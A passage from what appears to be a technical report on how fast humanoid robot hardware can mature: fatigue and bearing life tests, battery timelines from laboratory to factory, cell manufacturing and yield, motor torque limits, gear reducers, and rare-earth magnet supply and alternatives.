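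These tests are quick. At 50 strides a minute, a robot's leg goes through ten million cycles in 3,333 hours of walking, or 417 eight-hour shifts. Loading speed makes little difference to most metals at room temperature, so a machine can load a small metal bar 50 times a second and complete ten million cycles in 2.3 days. Fibre composites heat up if they flex too fast, so they need a slower test, which takes 23 days at five cycles a second. Neither test covers welds, screw holes or corrosion, so the finished frame still has to be tested on a rig.

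Bearings have a standard formula for life:

L₁₀ = (C / P)³ million revolutions

P is the load, and C is the load at which 90 per cent of bearings survive a million revolutions. L₁₀ is the number of revolutions that 90 per cent survive at load P. A ball bearing with a C of 10 kilonewtons (kN) that carries 1 kN has an L₁₀ of 1,000 million revolutions, or about 8,300 hours at 2,000 rpm. At 2 kN its L₁₀ is an eighth of that, about 1,040 hours.

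By the same cube law, testers can raise the load and finish in 43 days instead of 347. If they raise it too far, however, the balls dent their track or break through the film of lubricant, and the bearing fails in a way it would not in service. The formula also assumes full turns, but a robot's joint swings back and forth, and small swings may not spread the lubricant properly.

Shocks cause most of the damage. Suppose a bearing makes 90 per cent of its revolutions at normal load and 10 per cent at three times that load, the ratio Frey and colleagues gave for the peak force on a running quadruped. Wear rises with the cube of the load, so the average wear rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 27, or 3.6 times the rate at normal load, and the bearing lasts 28 per cent as long as it would under a steady normal load. The revolutions at the higher load cause three quarters of the wear. A bench test with a smooth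 load would not reproduce this wear, so testers need to record the forces in a walking robot and replay them.

Gear teeth wear at the surface, which gradually increases play, and can crack at the root. The thin cup of a strain-wave reducer flexes twice for every turn of the motor. At 2,000 rpm it flexes ten million times in 42 hours, so it can survive only if the stress of normal use stays below its fatigue limit. A fall or a hard landing may push the stress over that limit and start a crack. Testers can detect wear early by measuring play, but they may get very little warning of a crack.

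Few lifetimes have been published for humanoid joints, and even fewer for hands. Reducer catalogues are a starting point, and they commonly rate strain-wave reducers for 7,000 to 10,000 hours at a set torque and speed, or about three and a half to five years of single shifts. If walking imposed the same mix of loads as in the bearing example, 7,000 hours would fall to about 1,900, or about one year of single shifts. Figure 02 robots spent 11 months on car production lines, but this doesn't establish how long any joint lasts, because technicians can replace worn ones.

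The more joints a robot has, the more reliable each one must be. If each of 40 joints has a 90 per cent chance of lasting 8,300 hours, and they fail independently, only 1.5 per cent of robots will run that long without a joint failing. To be 90 per cent confident that at least nine robots in ten will last, a maker has to run 22 of them for 8,300 hours without a breakdown. A maker can pay for more robots, but the test still takes almost a year of continuous running.

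### Choosing what to shorten and what to skip

| Way to save time | Where it works best | Saving | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test many samples at once | every part | more designs compared, no shorter test | rare failures need very large samples |
| Heat | storage of cells | about 6 times for 30 °C | another reaction takes over, or the test misses damage from cold |
| Cycle faster | metal samples | about 60 times compared with walking | welds and corrosion go untested |
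| Raise the load | bearings | 8 times for doubled load | dents or loss of lubricant |
| Predict from early data | lithium-ion cells similar to known ones | about 10 times per design | large overestimates for a new chemistry |
| Sell before the test ends | parts that are cheap to replace | the remaining test time | recalls and repairs |

A robot maker has more freedom to sell before life tests are finished with batteries than with gears. If cells wear out after 500 cycles instead of 1,000, the owner of the 2 kWh robot needs another $200 worth of cells, and a robot that swaps its own packs loses little working time. Replacing a worn reducer requires taking a leg apart, and if the reducer fails without warning, a 70 kg machine may fall on someone. Makers also have less freedom to sell early with any cell that might catch fire. Cutting safety tests short is a bad way to save time, and buyers'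 approval rules usually forbid it.

Selling early is less risky if the laboratory cycles cells faster than customers do. A cell on a two-hour cycle completes 12 cycles a day, while a robot on a single shift completes two, so the laboratory would see cells fail from cycling long before most owners did. The maker could then change the charging limits with a software update or replace the packs. The laboratory has no such lead on calendar ageing. An army that keeps robots charged in a depot for an emergency needs to know how their cells will perform after five or ten years, and for a new chemistry the only early evidence will come from heated tests.

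## Taking a new battery or alloy from laboratory to mass production

Lithium-ion batteries took either 15 years or five to get from a working laboratory cell to commercial sale, depending on which cell counts as the first. Stanley Whittingham built a rechargeable lithium cell at Exxon in 1976, and Sony began selling lithium-ion cells in 1991. Frith and colleagues note that Akira Yoshino, another of the inventors, dates the battery's birth to 1986, when early prototypes passed their safety tests. A forecast for the next battery based on past delays needs to measure every delay from the same milestone.

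### How long earlier cells took

The table below measures time from when a laboratory first showed the new electrode or electrolyte working in a rechargeable cell. First sale means a product for paying customers, not a test sample. Mass use means at least a tenth of the cells in some large market, such as laptops or electric cars. Companies seldom publish the date of a first sale, so many of the dates are approximate.

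| Cell type | Works in a laboratory | First sale | Mass use | Years to first sale | Years to mass use | Years to first sale from another start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium-ion with cobalt oxide | 1980 | 1991 | late 1990s | 11 | about 17 | 15 from Whittingham's cell, 5 from Yoshino's prototypes |
| Lithium iron phosphate | 1997 | 2002–2006 | about 2014 | 5–9 | about 17 | 2–6 from the first carbon-coated particles (about 2000) |
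| Nickel-manganese-cobalt | 2001 | about 2005 | about 2010 | about 4 | about 9 | about 6 from the first oxides of all three metals (1999) |
| Graphite with a little silicon oxide | late 1990s | by 2013 | about 2018 | about 15 | about 20 | nearly 40 from early work on lithium-silicon alloys (mid-1970s) |
| Sodium-ion | 2000 | 2021–2023 | not yet | 21–23 | 26 so far | 41–43 from the first sodium-storing electrodes (1980) |
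| Solid-state lithium-metal, car-sized, room temperature | early 1990s, as a thin film | not yet | not yet | over 30 so far | over 30 so far | about 16 so far from QuantumScape's founding (2010) |

Nickel-manganese-cobalt cells took the least time to go from laboratory to mass production. Their oxide has the same layered structure as cobalt oxide, and cell makers could spread it on foil with the machines they already had. Solid-state cells need a new separator, usually a new negative electrode, and often new machinery to make both.

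The solid-state row also depends on how "solid-state" is defined. Frith and colleagues note that tiny thin-film versions are already sold for medical devices, and that the French company Bolloré put lithium-metal cells with a polymer electrolyte into city cars and buses. Bolloré's cells work only at 50 to 80 °C, which would be a drawback in a robot that has to start from cold.

All but one of the types in the table reached customers, so their average wait is too optimistic an estimate for a new idea, which may never reach them. General Motors nearly invested in Envia, a start-up from Argonne National Laboratory, but could not reproduce Envia's results. Dyson bought the solid-state company Sakti3 for $90 million in 2015 and wrote off the investment three years later.

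### From grams to tonnes

Two grams of nickel-rich oxide are enough for about a hundred coin cells. A 78 Ah cell like those in Volkswagen's ID.3 needs about 390 g, and a plant that makes 10 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of cells a year needs about 13,500 tonnes. Each increase in scale can change the product, because a large furnace heats powder less evenly than a small one.

Chemical companies have long experience with this problem. Frith and colleagues think developers more often overlook the supply chain, which can involve dozens of companies. In 2023 nobody made lithium sulfide in the quantities that sulfide-based solid electrolytes would require, so developers of cells that use these electrolytes had to create a supply while still working on the battery.

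Material shortages that would limit battery production for cars may matter less for robots. One common ceramic electrolyte contains lanthanum, and Frith and colleagues estimate that 1 GWh of cells would take about 255 tonnes of it. The world produced about 50,000 tonnes of lanthanum in 2019, enough for about 200 GWh of cells. A million robots with 2 kWh packs would need only 2 GWh, or about 1 per cent of that year's production.

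### The A- to D-samples

Developers then build a pilot line, a small version of the production line, to make cells for customers to test. Car makers ask for four generations of samples, following guidelines from the German car industry association:

- A-samples are prototypes. They have to be safe, work properly and have their final dimensions, but they can fall short on life and performance.
- B-samples have the final design, which the supplier can no longer change.
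- C-samples come from series production, and the customer builds trial packs from them.
- D-samples come from full-scale production and are ready for formal approval.

The number of cells to test grows from hundreds of A-samples to tens of thousands of C-samples. If each cell were the size of those in the ID.3, 300 A-samples would contain about 120 kg of oxide, and 30,000 C-samples would contain about 12 tonnes. Car makers also expect fewer than ten defective cells in a million.

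Fixing the design at the B-sample limits how quickly AI discoveries can reach customers. If software finds a better electrolyte a month later, the supplier has to save it for the next model or repeat part of the approval. Grundish, writing for the Volta Foundation, an association of battery professionals, estimates that qualifying a new material for a very large battery plant takes three to four years, not including the research that produced the material. He thinks material makers and cell makers could shorten this time by working more closely together.

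Robot makers can set easier terms, and one that needs cells for only a thousand robots might accept A- or B-samples.

### Building the plant

A new battery plant usually takes several years to start production. Frith and colleagues estimate that reaching an output of 4 to 20 GWh a year costs $1 billion to $10 billion. Car makers want proof that a supplier can produce on this scale before they approve its cells, so the supplier has to spend much of the money before it has a firm order.

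Few robot makers could justify such a plant, because one that produced 10 GWh a year would fill five million 2 kWh packs. Robots will therefore mostly use cells developed for cars, electronics or drones, unless a pilot line can supply enough. A pilot line that makes 1,000 cells a day, at 20 Wh each, fills ten robot packs a day. Prior (2026) reports in *QuantumScape (NASDAQ: QS) Draws Undervalued Case* that QuantumScape plans a 100 MWh line for batteries in AI data centres. The same output would supply 50,000 robots a year.

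### Making a cell, and making it well

Lechner and colleagues modelled a 10 GWh plant in Germany, using figures from the literature and industry experts. The machines work fast until the electrolyte is added, and the steps after that are slower.

| Step | Speed or duration |
|---|---|
| Coat metal foil with electrode paste and dry it | 80 metres a minute |
| Press the coating | 100 metres a minute |
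| Slit the foil into strips | 60 metres a minute |
| Wind the electrodes and separator into a roll | 47 to 66 metres a minute |
| Weld the contacts | 18 cells a minute |
| Let the electrolyte soak in | 6 hours |
| Formation: charge and discharge the cell for the first time, which builds the protective film on the graphite | 8 hours |
| Ageing: store the cell and watch for a drop in voltage | 10 days |
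| Final test | 6 seconds |

The ten days of ageing reveal cells that slowly discharge themselves, for example because of a tiny internal short circuit. Ageing takes up space but doesn't reduce the plant's output, since new cells go into storage as older ones leave. If the plant makes large cylindrical cells of about 99 Wh, it produces roughly 280,000 a day and has 2.8 million in storage at any time.

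The wait also slows learning. If engineers change the coating to prevent short circuits, they won't know for almost 11 days whether the change worked. They can try several changes at once on different batches, but if each change depends on the last result, they can make only about 34 in a year. Some faults take even longer to appear. Lechner and colleagues assume that the plant takes nine cells from every shift and cycles three for three months, three for six months, and the other three until they wear out.

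Yield is the share of cells that pass quality checks. Making a cell takes about 14 steps, including mixing, drying and sealing. If 99 per cent of cells pass each step, only 87 per cent pass all of them. A yield of 98.6 per cent requires 99.9 per cent to pass each step. Materials account for about four fifths of a cell's cost, so a low yield is expensive. A plant that throws away half its cells without recovering any material uses twice as much material for each cell it sells as a plant that throws away none.

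Even a low rate of undetected faulty cells can affect many packs, because each pack contains many cells. A 2 kWh pack built from 18 Wh cells contains about 111. If one cell in a thousand is defective, about one pack in ten has a bad cell. At the car industry's limit of ten defective cells in a million, about one pack in 900 does.

AI can help by using production data to find the causes of faults, or by spotting bad cells before the ageing step. The companies with the most data will benefit first. Scientific American reports that CATL, the Chinese battery maker, typically has more than 3,000 sensors on a production line. Halle Cheeseman, a battery scientist and former US government programme director, doubts that American manufacturers would know where to put 300 sensors.

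### Solid-state cells: QuantumScape, Factorial and Donut Lab

QuantumScape has spent 15 years on solid-state batteries and accumulated a deficit of more than $3.9 billion. Its cell has a thin ceramic separator and leaves the factory without a negative electrode. Lithium from the positive electrode forms a metal layer on the first charge, so the company doesn't have to buy or handle lithium foil.

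Tim Holme, QuantumScape's co-founder and chief technology officer, told Scientific American that the company's researchers used density functional theory, a computational method, to develop a ceramic that stays stable against lithium. Learning to make the ceramic in thin, flawless sheets then took much longer than choosing it. It is brittle, and a type of defect that hardly matters when making only a few cells can ruin many in mass production.

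The company's biggest manufacturing advance was a new heat treatment called Cobra, which bakes the ceramic in minutes instead of hours. If baking took ten minutes instead of five hours, the same furnace could process 30 times as much ceramic. Holme says the company was lucky, because the ceramic might not have kept its properties after such quick baking. A simulation of the finished crystal would not have shown whether it would.

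QuantumScape opened an automated pilot line, the Eagle Line, in February 2026. In a July letter, it told shareholders that the line's main machines were available more than 90 per cent of the time and that it aimed to double cell output in the second half of the year. It also acknowledged that past delays in raising sample production had slowed its development. In the first half of 2026 it spent $167 million on research and development and only $15 million on property and equipment, so it was evidently still spending mainly on learning how to make the cell and had not begun to pay for a large factory.

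QuantumScape may never build its own plant. Since 2024 it has planned to license the design to manufacturers, including Volkswagen's battery company PowerCo, which has offered up to $131 million over two years if QuantumScape meets milestones. Licensing saves QuantumScape the cost of a plant, but a licensee still has to build one. Grundish notes that battery licences often include little about production methods or equipment, which leaves the buyer a lot of work. He adds that no battery technology had been fully commercialised through licensing when he wrote.

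QuantumScape (2026) has since announced a successor called Osprey, which also replaces the liquid in the positive electrode with a solid. In early tests at ordinary atmospheric pressure, cells kept about 80 per cent of their capacity after 1,000 full cycles. Many solid-state cells work only when squeezed hard, and the clamps add weight, so a cell that works at atmospheric pressure would be useful in a robot. The projected energy density is about 1,100 Wh/L, compared with 844 Wh/L for the present cell. The announcement gives no date for mass production.

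Factorial chose a material that is easier to manufacture. Its polymer electrolyte and very thin lithium layer should let a factory keep about 80 per cent of its lithium-ion equipment. In 2025 a Mercedes-Benz with Factorial cells drove 1,205 km from Stuttgart to Malmö without stopping, and Stellantis began road tests in June 2026. The drive showed that the cells can power a car, but it did not test manufacturing yield or calendar life. Factorial may still reach mass production sooner than QuantumScape because it has less machinery to invent.

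Donut Lab, a start-up, skipped these steps. It claimed to have a solid-state cell, but the cell seems to have been a lithium-ion one. The company released no data to support its boldest claims, and in June 2026 the battery researcher and YouTuber Ryan Hughes and outside experts presented the evidence against those claims. A robot maker can check such claims by asking for a few dozen cells, weighing and cycling them, and having a laboratory cut one open.

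Promised dates deserve similar caution. Toyota says its cars will start using solid-state cells within two years (by about 2028), but in 2017 it was aiming for the early 2020s. In 2018 Volkswagen hoped to have a production line for QuantumScape's cells by 2025. Cheeseman's best guess is that solid-state cells will reach mainstream electric cars in the early 2030s, but he isn't confident in that date. Some developers will fail before then. At least 14 Western battery start-ups have failed since January 2025 while trying to move from pilot lines to large factories.

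### Changes that fit existing plants

Battery makers can move much faster when they don't need a new kind of plant. In 2018 the price of cobalt approached $100,000 a tonne. Chinese companies responded by introducing NMC811, a nickel-rich oxide with only 6 per cent cobalt by weight, about two years earlier than the industry had expected. This was possible because the material was nearly ready and could be made with production steps similar to those already in use. High prices shortened the last part of its development, but they would have done little to speed up a material that nobody yet knew how to make.

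Cell-to-pack design was quicker still because it didn't change the cell chemistry. Pack makers used to put cells into modules, each with its own casing, and then fit the modules into a pack. In 2020 Chinese companies began putting large iron-phosphate cells directly into the pack. According to Frith and colleagues, cells fill about 64 per cent of such a pack's volume, compared with 35 to 40 per cent before, so the same cells provide 60 to 80 per cent more energy per litre of pack. Cells usually improve in energy per litre by 2 to 3 per cent a year, so better cells alone would have taken about two decades to achieve the same gain.

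Humanoid packs may have similar room for improvement, because they too lose much of their cells' energy density. The gain will probably be smaller than in a car, because electronics and casing take up a larger share of a small pack. But a robot maker can redesign its own pack without waiting for a battery company, and AI design tools can help with the layout and cooling.

A change to a battery usually reaches mass production faster the more of the existing production line it can use. Silicon has followed this pattern. Cell makers mixed 2 to 10 per cent silicon oxide into their graphite and kept using their existing coating machines. Electrodes with more than 30 per cent silicon need new binders and electrolytes, and in 2023 Frith and colleagues judged that car cells of this type were still at the laboratory stage. To forecast how soon a new cell will reach mass production, it helps to know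 which machines a factory would have to replace and who makes the replacements.

### Steels designed by computer

New alloys have an advantage over new battery cells because steel mills can usually melt them in furnaces they already own. QuesTek, an American company, designs steels by calculating which crystals will form at each temperature, using databases of measured thermodynamic properties. Its engineers adjust the recipe on a computer until they expect it to give the strength and toughness they want, then melt only a few trial batches.

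QuesTek's first aircraft steel, Ferrium S53, took about 11 years to get from design to flight. The company started designing this corrosion-resistant steel for landing gear in about 1999, and a US Air Force training jet first flew with it in December 2010. A later steel, Ferrium M54, took about seven years from the start of design in 2007 to approval for the arresting hook of a Navy training jet in about 2014.

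| Steel | Design began | In service or approved | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrium S53 | about 1999 | 2010, first flight | about 11 |
| Ferrium M54 | 2007 | about 2014, approval | about 7 |

The second steel took less time, but how much of the gain came from better software can't be determined from these two cases. They had different end points and parts, and by the second the designers had already been through the approval process. Much of the time went into melting full-sized batches, measuring their properties, writing specifications and testing finished parts.

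A robot's leg doesn't need airworthiness approval, so its maker could adopt a new steel sooner than an aircraft maker could. The robot maker would still want to test several production batches for fatigue, because impurities and uneven cooling can start cracks that a small laboratory sample wouldn't have. Laboratories can run most of these tests in days or weeks.

### Why the delays happened

*Cold War computers, California supercars, and the pursuit of lithium-ion power* (Eisler, 2016) traces lithium-ion's 15-year wait to several causes. Exxon took up batteries after the 1973 oil embargo. Whittingham's cell had a lithium-metal electrode, which could grow spikes, short-circuit and catch fire. John Goodenough's group at Oxford then developed the cobalt oxide electrode, but battery makers turned it down because they had no safe negative electrode to pair with it. By then oil prices were falling,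 and interest in electric cars faded. Goodenough, short of money, gave up his rights to the patent.

Sony started work in 1985, when a carbon electrode looked feasible, and had a product on sale six years later. It had a clear use for the battery in its portable electronics and could adapt machines that had coated magnetic tape. Better software might have found the carbon electrode sooner and saved part of the first nine years, but it would not have changed the low oil prices that also slowed development.

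Demand and law caused much of the delay in other cases too:

- Iron phosphate conducted electricity poorly until researchers coated its particles with carbon. A legal battle over licences then complicated its use until the early 2010s, and Chinese subsidies later favoured cells with higher energy density.
- Sodium-ion cells had few buyers while lithium was cheap, and interest grew when lithium prices soared in 2021 and 2022.
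- Silicon waited mainly on knowledge, since nobody could stop it from swelling and cracking.
- Solid-state cells have had money and willing customers for more than a decade. Their makers have lacked knowledge, mostly of how to produce thin, flawless layers and keep them in contact with the electrodes.

AI can shorten delays caused by a lack of knowledge, and the solid-state battery case suggests that knowledge of manufacturing will matter more than new candidate materials. Companies gain this knowledge by running machines and cutting open failed cells, so AI will speed up this learning most where a pilot line already produces plenty of data. With more money, a company can add pilot lines and start building its plant before testing ends. Construction and rounds of samples would still take time, although AI and money can both reduce the number of rounds.

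Demand may change fastest. Scientific American reports that slow electric-car sales in the United States have pushed QuantumScape and Factorial towards data centres, robotics and military drones. Drone operators usually swap batteries or use them only once, so they can accept a short cycle life, and defence buyers care less about price. Drones also need fewer and smaller cells than cars do, so a pilot line can supply them. High-energy solid-state cells could therefore reach military drones several years before they are cheap and durable enough for most walking robots.

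## Improving electric motors, gears and magnets

Neodymium magnets, the strongest commercially available, are so close to their theoretical limit that perfecting them would add only about 5 to 12 per cent to a motor's torque. By comparison, measurements on one robot arm imply that adding a fan would let its motors sustain about 75 per cent more torque. Most of the improvements robot joints could get soon would come from cooling, gearing and shape, and software can search for better designs quickly. New magnet materials matter mainly because China dominates the supply of current ones.

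### Where a motor's torque comes from

A typical robot motor has copper windings on a fixed part, the stator, and permanent magnets on a turning part, the rotor. The magnets' field and the current in the windings push against each other along the rotor's surface. Engineers divide this force by the surface area to get the shear stress, σ. A rotor of radius r and length L has a curved surface of 2πrL, so the force is 2πrLσ. It acts at a distance r from the axis, which gives

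torque = 2πr²Lσ

For a rotor with a radius of 4 cm, a length of 2 cm and a shear stress of 20 kilopascals (kPa), the torque is 2π × 0.04² × 0.02 × 20,000, or about 4 Nm. A 10:1 reducer raises this to 40 Nm, or 36 Nm if it loses a tenth to friction. The 30 kg robot standing on one bent knee needed 44 Nm, so this motor would be slightly too weak.

Doubling a motor's length doubles both its torque and its weight. Doubling the radius quadruples the torque, while the weight of a thin, ring-shaped motor only about doubles. *Alternative Metrics to Select Motors for Quasi-Direct Drive Actuators* (2022) therefore describes a large radius as the usual choice for joints with low gear ratios. But a wide rotor is harder to speed up and slow down. In *Draft*, Nguyen, Coelho and Kim (2026) surveyed 114 robot actuators and found that rotor inertia rises with the fourth power of the radius, so doubling the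 radius multiplies the inertia by 16.

The survey also shows that larger actuators have higher torque density. A typical actuator with a peak torque of 40 Nm weighs about 0.76 kg, for a torque density of 52 Nm/kg. One with a peak torque of 130 Nm weighs about 1.67 kg, for 78 Nm/kg. A fair comparison therefore needs actuators of similar peak torque.

### Limits from iron and heat

Shear stress is roughly the magnetic field in the gap between rotor and stator multiplied by the current per metre of circumference. A field of 0.8 tesla and a current of 25,000 amperes per metre give the 20 kPa in the example.

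The stator's iron teeth, which sit between the windings, carry the field from the gap and limit its strength. If the teeth take up half the circumference, the field inside them is twice as strong as in the gap, or 1.6 tesla. Iron saturates near 2 tesla, so this motor's gap field could rise to about 1 tesla at most, a gain of 25 per cent. Wider teeth would carry more field but leave less room for copper.

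Heat limits the current a motor can carry, so its continuous torque depends on how fast it can shed heat. *Quasi-Direct Drive for Low-Cost Compliant Robotic Manipulation* (2019) reports that a robot arm shed 0.3 W for each degree it was warmer than its surroundings, and 0.93 W with a fan. At 60 °C above its surroundings, it could therefore shed 18 W without the fan and 56 W with it. Because the heat in the copper rises with the square of the torque, shedding 3.1 times as much heat allows √3.1, or about 1.76, times the torque. Fans and liquid cooling add weight and parts that can fail, and a fan draws in dust.

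A motor can exceed its continuous torque for a short time, because the copper takes a while to heat up. A robot can use this peak torque to catch itself from a fall, but it needs continuous torque to carry a crate across a warehouse. *AGILOped* lists 18 Nm rated and 40 Nm peak for its joint, and at the peak the windings produce almost five times as much heat. A tiny motor in *High Torque Density PCB Axial Flux Permanent Magnet Motor for Micro Robots* (2025) has a stall torque more than six times what it can hold continuously.

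The table separates the two kinds of figure. It includes a low-ratio joint from *Cycloidal Quasi-Direct Drive Actuator Designs with Learning-based Torque Estimation for Legged Robotics* (2024). The last two rows come from *Task-Oriented Co-Design and Optimization of Geared Actuators for Robotic Applications*, in which Huang, Dong and Zhao (2026) compared a joint they had designed by computer with a commercial one, the DM8009.

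| Joint | Gear ratio | Continuous or rated (Nm/kg) | Peak (Nm/kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R90, hip and knee of *X2-N* | 16 | – | 121 |
| Low-ratio cycloidal joint | 10 | 27 | 64 |
| *AGILOped*'s joint | 36 | 33 | 73 |
| DM8009 | 9 | 22 | 45 |
| Computer-designed joint | 33 | 36 | 68 |

The R90's 121 Nm/kg is more than three times the computer-designed joint's 36, but this overstates its advantage because the first figure is a peak and the second a continuous rating. In the four joints with both figures, the peak is about 1.9 to 2.4 times the continuous rating. If the R90 followed this pattern, its continuous rating would be between 50 and 64 Nm/kg.

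Peak torque also has no agreed duration. *Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids* (Sunbeam, 2025) proposes testing joints when they are already warm and counting only the torque at which they heat up by less than 0.5 °C a second. Even within that limit, a joint could warm by almost 30 °C in a minute, so a buyer needs to know how long the joint can hold its peak torque and what torque it can hold indefinitely.

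### Choosing a reducer

*Compact Gearboxes for Modern Robotics* (López García, Crispel and colleagues, 2020) compared catalogue figures for industrial reducers, most with ratios of about 100:1. Backlash is the play between gear teeth. The table gives a closely related measure, lost motion, in arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree). One arcminute at the shoulder moves a hand 70 cm away by 0.2 mm.

| Reducer | Efficiency | Lost motion (arcminutes) | Nominal torque per kg of reducer (Nm/kg) | Torque to start it turning, unloaded (% of nominal input) |
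|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | 92–94% | 4–11 | 28–39 | 0.5–0.7 |
| Strain-wave | 70–84% | under 1 | 42–79 | 10–45 |
| Cycloidal | 74–87% | 1 or less | 29–64 | 16–64 |

Strain-wave reducers are the lightest for their torque, but they waste more energy in use than the table shows. López García and colleagues note that the average efficiency of these reducers quickly drops below 40 to 50 per cent when load and speed change often, as they do in a robot working with people. Cycloidal reducers withstand shocks best.

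*Influences of different parameters on selected properties of gears for robot-like systems* (Oberneder, Landler and colleagues, 2024) analysed manufacturers' data on about 1,000 gearboxes. All three types of gearbox were less efficient at light loads, and strain-wave gearboxes lost more efficiency in the cold than planetary ones. Planetary gearboxes became less efficient above a ratio of about 10:1, probably because they then need a second set of gears.

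A low gear ratio also reduces the inertia that the rotor adds at the joint, which is the rotor's own inertia multiplied by the square of the ratio. Nguyen and colleagues' formula gives a rotor inertia of about 0.00017 kg m² for a motor with a 5 cm outer radius. That rotor adds 0.017 kg m² at the joint through a 10:1 reducer and 1.7 kg m² through a 100:1 reducer. A 1 kg foot at the end of a 40 cm shank has an inertia of 0.16 kg m² about the knee, so with the 100:1 reducer the rotor adds as much inertia as more than ten such feet.

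A designer who chose a 100:1 reducer would use a smaller motor, which recovers part of the loss. If the rotor shrank in proportion until it gave a tenth of the torque, its inertia would fall by a factor of about 21. The inertia at the leg would still be nearly five times as high as with the large motor and the 10:1 reducer.

Roller screws suit legs that have to push hard in a straight line. A ring of threaded rollers between the screw and its nut spreads the load over many contacts, so the screw tolerates heavy loads and shocks. Efficiency is typically 80 to 90 per cent, and makers can remove nearly all the play by preloading the nut, though this adds friction. But a screw acts like a gearbox with a high ratio. If one turn moves the rod 5 mm, and the rod pushes 50 mm from the joint, the effective ratio is 2π × 50 / 5, or about 63:1.

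Low-ratio drives can be precise enough for arms too. *AthenaZero* (2026), a two-armed robot for fast manipulation, uses ratios of 10:1 or less and angled gear teeth. These limit play in the gears to about 2.8 arcminutes, or 0.6 mm at a hand 70 cm away. The low-ratio cycloidal joint had 7 arcminutes of play and an efficiency of 82 per cent, and an outside torque of about 2 Nm could turn it.

### How strong a magnet can get

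Engineers rate a magnet by its maximum energy product, which measures how much magnetic energy each cubic metre can supply to the space outside. In an ideal magnet, an opposing field H reduces the internal field B in a straight line:

B = Bᵣ − μ₀H

Bᵣ is the magnet's field with no opposing field, and μ₀ is a constant, 4π × 10⁻⁷. The product B × H is largest when H = Bᵣ / 2μ₀, so

maximum energy product = Bᵣ² / 4μ₀

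A perfect neodymium-iron-boron magnet has a remanence (Bᵣ) of about 1.61 tesla, which gives a maximum energy product of 515 kilojoules per cubic metre (kJ/m³). According to *Database of novel magnetic materials for high-performance permanent magnet development* (2019), the best such magnets reach 470 kJ/m³, or 91 per cent of that limit. Ordinary commercial grades are weaker. The best one listed in an older *FAQ* from the supplier Dexter Magnetic Technologies is equivalent to about 414 kJ/m³.

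The possible gain in torque is smaller than the gain in energy product, because torque depends on the field, which rises with the square root of the energy product. Going from 470 to 515 kJ/m³ would strengthen the field by 5 per cent, and going from 414 to 515 would strengthen it by 12 per cent.

Another material could in principle do better. Pure iron, at about 2.15 tesla, would have a limit of 920 kJ/m³ if it could hold its magnetisation, but even a weak opposing field reverses it. The opposing field that a magnet can withstand is its coercivity, and *Micromagnetics of rare-earth efficient permanent magnets* (2019) shows that reaching the full energy product requires a coercivity of at least half the magnetisation. Even a magnet with twice the energy product would be hard to exploit. It could strengthen the field by up to 41 per cent, but the stator teeth in the example would saturate after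 an increase of 25 per cent.

Coercivity, a magnet's resistance to being demagnetized, has much more room to improve. It falls as a magnet warms, so a burst of high current can permanently weaken a hot magnet in a robot's motor. Magnet makers add small amounts of dysprosium or terbium, two scarce rare earths, to prevent this.

### China's export controls

China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earths. Since April 2025 its exporters have needed a licence for each sale of seven of these elements, including dysprosium and terbium. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports that this rule is still in force. Neodymium isn't one of the seven, so the rule mainly affects magnets for motors that run hot.

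In October 2025 China announced wider controls, which added five elements and covered goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. Baskaran (2025), in *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains*, warned that the controls applied to products with even traces of Chinese material. China suspended them for a year after talks with Washington, and in November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027.

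China has also targeted companies trying to build a supply elsewhere. In June 2026 it put ten American firms on its export control list, including the rare-earth producers MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. According to Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back*, this is largely symbolic for magnet exports but likely to raise costs and cause delays for American defence and rare-earth projects. A government planning a robot army would therefore have to stockpile magnets, secure licences or find another supply.

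### Searching for magnets without rare earths

Software has already produced lists of possible replacements. Jami, Bhagat and Bhattacharya (2025), in *Data-driven high-throughput search*, screened two-element alloys and picked ten. *Accelerated discovery and design of Fe-Co-Zr magnets with tunable magnetic anisotropy* (2025) lists 9 stable and 81 slightly unstable compounds of iron, cobalt and zirconium. Both lists come from calculations, which can estimate a crystal's magnetisation and how strongly it tends to align along one direction. But coercivity also depends on the size and boundaries of the grains in a finished magnet, which these searches leave out because they model perfect crystals.

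One of the two candidates that Jami and colleagues consider new, Fe₈N, has the same ratio of iron to nitrogen as Fe₁₆N₂, an iron nitride known since the 1950s. Fe₈N would be new only if its crystal structure is different, which is worth checking carefully because an oxide that MatterGen generated turned out to be already known.

Materials Nexus, a British company, has made samples of a rare-earth-free magnet called MagNex. It announced the magnet in June 2024 and said development had taken three months. *AI helps quickly develop rare earth-free permanent magnet* reports the company's claims that its software analysed 100 million compositions and that the material costs a fifth as much as the material in current rare-earth magnets.

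The company then worked with the University of Sheffield for a year on a project called DREAM. Its software proposed alloys every three months, and the university melted them, measured their magnetic properties and returned the results. The university's *Collaboration rapidly develops rare-earth-free materials* says this approach could cut research and development from about five years to one. But the partners had produced only a miniature demonstration and were still planning to scale up. The article doesn't give the magnet's energy product or coercivity, so a motor designer can't tell from it whether the magnet would be useful in a robot.

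Iron nitride is much closer to mass production, and it did not come from an AI search. A US government programme funded the research at the University of Minnesota in 2011, and Niron Magnetics started in 2013 to sell the material. The crystal begins to break down at a few hundred °C, so the company can't bake powder into solid magnets at about 1,000 °C, as neodymium magnet makers do. It developed a different process and validated it in a pilot plant in 2022.

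By 2026 Niron was making magnets in a larger pilot plant and sending samples to customers. In January it and its partner Bimotal showed prototype motors. S&P Global's *CES 2026* describes the motors as intended for vehicles and robot actuators. Niron's first full plant is due to start production in 2027, according to Argus Media's *Niron secures $150mn loan for RE-free magnet plant* (2026). In 2024, Niron had expected it to open in 2026. Even if the plant opens on time, it will be 16 years after the first government funding.

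The plant should make 1,500 tonnes of magnets a year. A 3 mm thick ring of magnets around the example rotor would weigh about 110 g, so a robot with 30 such motors would need about 3.4 kg. The plant could therefore supply about 440,000 robots a year. That number would be lower if weaker magnets had to be thicker, and other industries will want the magnets too. Niron Magnetics (2026) is looking for a site for a second plant, with a capacity of up to 10,000 tons a year, but doesn't expect to start building until early 2028.

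### Motors and gears designed by computer

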